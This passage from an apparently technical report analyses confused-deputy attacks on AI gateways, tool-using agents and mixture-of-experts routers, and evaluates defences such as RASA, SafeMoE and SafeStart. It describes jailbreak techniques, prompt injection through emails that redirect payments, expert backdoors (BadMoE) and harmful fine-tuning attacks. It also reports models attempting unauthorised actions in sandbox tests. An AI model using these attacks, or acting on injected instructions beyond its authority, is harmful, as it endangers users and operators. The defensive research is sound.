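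### A gateway that trusts a rejected request

A clearer case involves a router that doesn't interpret the user's text. Companies often reach language models through a gateway, a program that passes requests from many customers to several running copies of a model, called deployments. When a deployment fails, the gateway stops using it for a period called a cooldown. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that customers had separate quotas but shared the records of which deployments were in cooldown.

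A customer who had exceeded the request limit could therefore affect everyone else. The gateway rejected the extra requests but counted each rejection as a failure of the deployment named in the request. Two rejected requests were enough to redirect another customer to a fallback, although neither had reached a model.

This case passes all five tests for a confused deputy. A customer has no permission to take a deployment out of service for other customers, but the gateway does. The customer names the deployment, as Tymshare's customer named the file BILL, and the gateway uses its own authority to change a record that the customer couldn't have changed directly. Gao and colleagues propose checking where a failure came from before updating the shared record, and they also tested cooldowns that apply only to the customer who triggered them. After the deployment had recovered, 54 of the victim's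 60 requests still went to the fallback with shared cooldowns, and none did with per-customer ones.

### Agents that choose tools

An agent also does a kind of routing, because it selects a tool for each step of a task. The tools may include a database, an email account or a payment service, and the agent often holds the credentials for all of them. In the salary example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the agent is allowed to read the personnel database but the employee isn't. The employee also names the data, so the case meets the narrow definition. Checking that the employee has logged in doesn't help, because the request really comes from the employee.

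In other attacks, the requester is an outsider whose text the agent reads while working for someone else. For example, an email might tell a shop's agent to change the account that receives the shop's income. The sender has no authority over the shop's money, but the agent does. None of the three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined is set up to catch this. LangChain usually checks the format of values, but a correctly formatted account number passes regardless of who supplied it. Developers can add a human approval step, but the toolkits don't require one by default.

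In a test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented unauthorised actions as necessary steps in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted these actions in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group, and at least one flagship model never made an attempt. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, so the figures don't show how often real attacks succeed.

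In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) divide the principals in these systems into five layers: the user, the company that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents it starts, and the tools. They point out that a tool can be both something an agent needs permission to use and a source of hostile instructions. An email account is both, for example, because anyone can send a message to it. They treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on text from a tool with the user's authority.

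The deputy is the agent, and the relevant routing is its choice of which tool to call and what values to send. None of the five layers contains experts.

### Experts that belong to different owners

Experts can also have owners. FlexOlmo, a design that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, lets organisations contribute to an MoE model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own data, alongside a fixed copy of a public expert that keeps the contributions compatible. The operator then combines the experts and can later leave any of them out without retraining the model. Because owners train their experts separately, each expert has a known origin, unlike the jointly trained experts in an ordinary MoE model.

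The principals are the data owners, the operator and the users, and the right in question is the use of a particular expert. An owner's right to withdraw doesn't create a confused deputy. No prompt can make the router select an expert that the operator has removed. While the expert is included, every user is allowed to benefit from it, so a prompt that steers towards it breaks no rule.

The situation changes if an owner restricts who may use the expert. Suppose a hospital contributes an expert trained on its records and allows only its own staff to use it, but the operator relies on the router to keep other people's text away. The router can send any text to the hospital's expert, so an outsider's prompt could get an answer shaped by an expert the outsider has no permission to use. This case passes the first four tests, so steering the router would be a confused-deputy attack. If the prompt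 also picks out the hospital's expert, for example by imitating its records, the case arguably passes the fifth test too.

A sensible operator would prevent this by removing the hospital's expert from the available set before the router selects experts for an outsider. AdapterSwap, a 2024 design, does something similar with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change what a model knows. It keeps separate adapters for different groups of documents and uses only those the user has clearance for. The permission check doesn't depend on the prompt, so changing the prompt can't bypass it.

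When several owners contribute experts, one of them could also supply a harmful expert. BadMoE, an attack described in 2025, shows that this kind of sabotage is possible in an ordinary MoE model. The attacker alters experts that the model rarely uses and publishes the model. Text containing a hidden trigger then makes the router select those experts, which produce the output the attacker wants.

That is a backdoor rather than a confused deputy, because the planted expert does what its maker intended without being tricked. The router could still be a confused deputy if owners had limited roles. For instance, if the operator allowed a contributor's expert to process only legal questions, but the contributor designed it to attract medical ones too, the router would give the contributor unauthorized influence over medical answers.

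Every case that meets the definition involves a rule about who may use or change a particular reply, model, deployment, database or expert. The rule exists before anyone sends a prompt, and an investigator could check whether a request broke it without knowing whether the answer was harmful. A router can break such a rule when it can access things the requester can't and selects among them without checking the requester's permissions.

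## Defences at the level of experts, routes and permissions

A permission check needs a rule about who may do what, and an ordinary MoE model has no such rule for its experts. To stop MoE models from giving harmful answers, researchers have instead retrained experts, kept routes fixed or changed how many experts run. Each defence is based on a different explanation of what goes wrong.

### Retraining the weak experts

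Liang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a whole MoE model to refuse a jailbreak can reduce harmful answers without fixing the experts that produced them. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so the router can learn to send jailbreak prompts to experts that already tend to refuse. The experts that gave the harmful answers may change very little, and a different prompt could reach them again.

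Their alternative, RASA, trains the experts and the router in turn:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one in plain form, which the model refuses, and one inside a jailbreak, which it answers. Retest the pairs in every round and drop any that no longer behave this way.
2. In each layer, select the 10–15% of experts whose activity rises most in the successful jailbreaks.
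3. Freeze everything else, including the router, and train the selected experts to refuse the jailbreak prompts.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router so that jailbreak prompts take routes closer to those of the refused prompts.
5. Repeat for three rounds.

Liang and colleagues call the selected experts "safety-critical", but in this report's terms they are under-aligned, because they are more active when the model complies.

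Step 4 is still useful after the experts have learned to refuse, because step 3 repairs only the experts that known jailbreaks use, and a new jailbreak could reach others. Retrained experts also change the hidden states that later routers receive, which can send harmless prompts to experts that now refuse too readily. In one test on OLMoE, leaving out step 4 raised the refusal rate on safe prompts by 12 percentage points.

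The table shows how often each model gave a harmless response to three jailbreaks, using requests held out of training. FlipAttack scrambles the characters of a request, DeepInception places it inside nested stories, and Persuasion rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. The last column shows how often the model refused safe prompts that sound sensitive.

| Model | Jailbreaks used in training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Safe prompts refused |
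|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | None (original) | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| OLMoE | FlipAttack | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| OLMoE | DeepInception | 38% | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| OLMoE | Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% | 24% |
| OLMoE | All three | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None (original) | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FlipAttack | 100% | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepInception | 2% | 100% | 19% | 9% |
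| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

RASA almost eliminates the jailbreaks it trains on. Its results on unseen jailbreaks are mixed, although Liang and colleagues report consistent improvements. Of the twelve results for a jailbreak left out of training, six were better than the original model's and six were two to nine points worse. Only two of the twelve reached 50%. RASA generalised better to new topics than to new jailbreaks. After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE still responded harmlessly to 87–99% of StrongREJECT requests that used them.

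RASA is less effective against attacks carried out over a conversation. OLMoE with RASA responded harmlessly only 20% of the time against X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack and adapt it over many turns. A version of RASA designed for conversations raised this to between 45% and 55%.

Training Qwen3-30B-A3B with RASA on all three jailbreaks raised its refusal rate on safe prompts from 5% to 24%. Retraining the whole model led to refusal rates of 50–97% on the same kind of prompt. Scores on general tests stayed roughly level with RASA.

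### Did the repair happen in the experts?

Liang and colleagues checked their explanation by making retrained OLMoE models process jailbreak prompts with the original model's routes. Harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61% in the fully retrained model, but only from 100% to 94–96% in the model retrained with RASA. The fully retrained model's refusals therefore depended partly on its new routes.

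The contrast between the two methods is not clean, because RASA had changed the routes much less, so restoring them disturbed the model less. The test also compares two versions of a model on the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether jailbreaks work on the original model by changing its routes.

In another test, returning the repaired experts to their original state cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts left the figure at 92%, but that is a weak control because RASA hadn't changed most of the experts. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model gives better evidence. It raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%, so most of the improvement was in the experts and not in the retrained router.

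In the test most relevant to routing attacks, an attacker with full access to the weights tried to avoid the repaired experts while also making the model comply. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after full retraining and 12% after RASA. This was one attack on one small model, but few defences in this field have been tested against an attack designed to beat them.

Expert-level repair can work even in a model with few obvious safety experts. Marbut and colleagues found few in Mixtral, and suggest that with only eight large experts per layer, each had to do varied work. Yet RASA made at least 97% of Mixtral's responses harmless when trained on all three jailbreaks. Since 10–15% of eight experts is about one per layer, it may be enough to teach refusal to an expert that handles a good share of the prompt, whether or not it specialises in safety. The choice of experts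 still matters, because selecting them at random made the models less capable and more likely to refuse safe prompts.

*SEAL* (2026) avoids the choice by aligning the shared expert, which processes every token whichever experts the router selects. Mixtral, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B have no shared expert, so the approach wouldn't work on them without a change to their design.

RASA also leaves attention unchanged. Marbut and colleagues found a mismatch between routing and the refusal signal, which *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) cites as a sign that attention plays a substantial part in refusal. Even if that is true, RASA's results show that retraining experts can be enough to defend against particular jailbreaks, though an attack that works mainly through attention might need a different repair.

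### Holding the routes in place

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples. A customer who includes harmful examples can undo much of the safety training. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that fine-tuning also shifts the routes of harmful requests, even when all the examples are benign.

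They measured drift at the last token of each harmful request. If the router gives expert $i$ a share $p_i$ of its total weight before fine-tuning and $q_i$ afterwards, the drift in a layer is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

$D$ is zero if the experts' shares don't change. It is about 0.13 if three experts go from shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The SafeMoE defence adjusts the model after each pass through the customer's data to reduce this drift on 100 harmful requests.

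In the main tests, 500 of the 5,500 training examples were harmful. Fine-tuning OLMoE on the full set to summarise dialogues raised its rate of unsafe answers from zero to 62%, but with SafeMoE the rate was 5%. On a database task, the rate was 64% without SafeMoE and 17% with it. Five larger models, fine-tuned on harmful examples alone, gave unsafe answers 67–84% of the time without the defence and 2–8% with it. SafeMoE added about 2% to the training time, and accuracy on the customer's task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning.

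Route drift and unsafe answers rose together during training, but this is weak evidence that drift caused the damage, because almost anything that changes steadily over training would show the same pattern. Stronger evidence is that SafeMoE also worked when fine-tuning could change every parameter, cutting unsafe answers from 58% to 2%. However, a router's scores depend on the hidden states it receives, so keeping the scores stable also tends to keep those states stable. SafeMoE may therefore work partly by preserving hidden states that lead to refusal, which could help a dense model as well.

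Zhang and colleagues got around SafeMoE with RASET, their method of retraining a few experts to comply. RASET produced usable harmful answers to 61.2% of requests on average across three models, and to 46.2% with SafeMoE in place. It never adjusts the router, so harmful requests mostly follow their usual routes to experts that no longer refuse. Stable routes therefore aren't sufficient for safety. However, the attacker in this test has the weights and could leave the defence out. The test doesn't show that a customer of a fine-tuning service could do the same, because the customer normally supplies only data.

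When Liang and colleagues compared SafeMoE with RASA, SafeMoE did little against jailbreak prompts, raising the share of harmless responses by four to eight points. This isn't surprising, since SafeMoE is meant to preserve a model's existing refusals, and these jailbreaks already defeated the original models.

### Two defences against Misrouter

Fei and colleagues tested two simple defences against their own attack. The first was extra safety training for experts that harmful requests rarely activate. The second left the experts unchanged and raised the router's scores for safety-linked experts, so that more text would reach them.

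| Defence | AdvBench success | StrongREJECT success | Routing score on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 80.0% | 3.78 |
| Training weak experts | 30.0% | 26.7% | 3.64 |
| Favouring safety-linked experts | 44.0% | 41.7% | 6.26 |

They describe both as "limited mitigation" and write that neither substantially reduces the attack success rate. This is hard to reconcile with their figures, which show large reductions. Training the weak experts stopped more than two thirds of the successful attacks on AdvBench, and favouring safety-linked experts stopped more than half. The remaining risk could still fairly be called unacceptable, since nearly a third of the attacks worked against the better defence.

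The strength of these results depends on whether the attacker could adapt to the defences. Prompts prepared against an undefended model may fail after almost any change to it, and new prompts might succeed again. When presenting the results, Fei and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the prompts again after adding each defence. If they reused the old prompts, the figures may overstate how well the defences work. They also expect both defences to make training more expensive or the model less useful, but they don't report measurements of either effect with the results.

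After the weak experts received safety training, the prompts scored slightly higher for matching the attack's preferred routing but succeeded far less often. The model refused even though the prompts still reached the kind of experts they were meant to reach. This fits the evidence from RASET and RASA that much of refusal depends on how experts process the prompts they receive.

### Running every expert at the start of an answer

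SafeStart, by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, addresses the weakening of refusal that can occur when an operator runs fewer experts to save time. Most of the damage happens while the model processes the prompt and begins its answer, so SafeStart runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the reduced number.

Under a jailbreak that discourages refusal, SafeStart brought the rate of harmful answers almost back to that of the unmodified models. With about two thirds of the experts running after the opening, the rate differed from the unmodified model's by −0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 for OLMoE. Without SafeStart, it rose by 6.6 to 18.4 points. On 889 further requests not used in the design, SafeStart left increases of 0.6 to 2.6 points. The weakest result was on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it removed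 only 56% of the increase.

The SafeStart repair gives up the time saved on processing the prompt, but it keeps at least 85% of the gain in writing speed for batches of 8 or 32 requests, because most of an answer comes after its first eight tokens. In a more realistic test on Qwen1.5-MoE, with requests arriving at random times, it kept 60–65% of the gain. This was partly because the model with fewer experts wrote shorter answers, which freed the server sooner. When every answer had the same length, SafeStart kept 72–83% of the gain.

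A jailbreak can move the decision to comply beyond the protected tokens. One that dictates the opening words of the answer raised the rate of harmful answers from Ling-lite, another open model, by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 points when the reduced number of experts ran throughout. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat SafeStart.

At best, SafeStart returns the model to its original level of safety. Qwen1.5-MoE answered nearly half of the harmful requests when a jailbreak discouraged refusal, even with all its experts running. RouteHijack and Misrouter also succeed against models that run every expert they were trained to use, so SafeStart has nothing to restore in those cases.

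### Labels and permissions inside a model

A simple example shows why provenance labels don't help inside a language model. Suppose a server gives each token of the developer's system prompt a label of 2 and each token of the user's message a label of 1, and every hidden state takes the lowest label of anything that influenced it. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so if $\ell_j$ is the label of the text at position $j$, the hidden states at position $t$ have the label

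$$L_t = \min(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_t)$$

With a system prompt of 20 tokens, a request of 10 and an answer of 50, the first 20 positions keep the label 2 and the other 60 get the label 1. These labels are correct but not useful. The user can't affect the routing of the first 20 tokens, and the whole answer comes from positions labelled 1, so reserving some experts for hidden states labelled 2 would close those experts to every answer, including harmless ones.

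More detailed labels wouldn't solve this, because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot is the same source that sends its ordinary questions.

Permissions attached to accounts don't need such labels. A server could block an account from using some experts before the router selects any, as with the hospital's expert, but in a jointly trained model this could also remove abilities that ordinary questions need. When Fei and colleagues masked the 10% of experts most active on ordinary questions, average accuracy on five language tests fell from 60.3% to 40.3% across six models. Masking other experts should do less damage, since these are among the worst to lose, but the result shows how much general ability can depend on a small group.

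### Where permissions do work

Permissions become useful where the model's output turns into a separate action, such as a payment, that a program outside the model can check. Labels can help here too, but a strict rule against letting outside text influence payments would stop an invoice-paying agent from paying anything, because it has to read the invoices. A more practical rule might let the invoice supply the amount, up to a limit, but require the account number to come from the company's own records. An instruction hidden in the invoice could then still change what the model writes, but it couldn't redirect the money.

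A service can apply the same approach to routing between models by removing the models an account may not use before the router processes the prompt. Such checks work equally well if every model is dense. None of them prevents a model from writing instructions for a weapon for someone who is allowed to send it questions. Preventing that requires checking the content of the text, because the text itself does the harm.

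### Defences that ignore the architecture

A classifier that reads the prompt or the answer can flag unsafe content whether or not the model has a router. In the Misrouter results, Fei and colleagues counted an attack as successful when Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer unsafe, so a service that ran the same classifier on each answer before sending it would have blocked every attack they counted as successful.

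That doesn't make Llama Guard 3 an adequate defence. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for harmful answers that it passes. Others had reported that Llama Guard 3 misses many successful jailbreaks, so Liang and colleagues double-checked their results with a different model. A stricter filter would also block more legitimate answers. Still, these are familiar problems with filtering any language model.

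A detector could also use a model's internal activity without depending on experts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared jailbreaks with benign prompts across several model families and found consistent, localised differences in attention. Dense and MoE models both have attention and hidden states, so a detector based on these signals could in principle work on either.

Some results suggest that MoE models benefit from safety training designed for them. SafeMoE left fewer unsafe answers than four defences designed for dense models. On OLMoE after the dialogue task, it left 5%, compared with 13–46% for the other four. RASA resisted a routing-aware attack far better than full retraining did. But RASA was trained on ordinary jailbreaks, not ones designed to steer a router, and it stopped those too. It is therefore a promising way to train MoE models against jailbreaks in general, but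 its results don't show that routing attacks need a separate remedy.

Liang and colleagues didn't make the comparison that would show such a need. They compared RASA with full retraining, SafeMoE and SteerMoE, none of which screens prompts or answers. They also didn't report how well the fully retrained model resisted an equally strong attack aimed only at the output. If that attack also succeeded about 60% of the time, the weakness would lie in the retraining and not specifically in the routes.

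The clearest need specific to MoE models is a refusal test for operators who change the number of experts, a setting dense models don't have. Accuracy tests can miss any damage to refusal. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues recommend testing refusal for each model and each method of reducing experts before using it. Their test of 1,416 prompts takes minutes on a single GPU.
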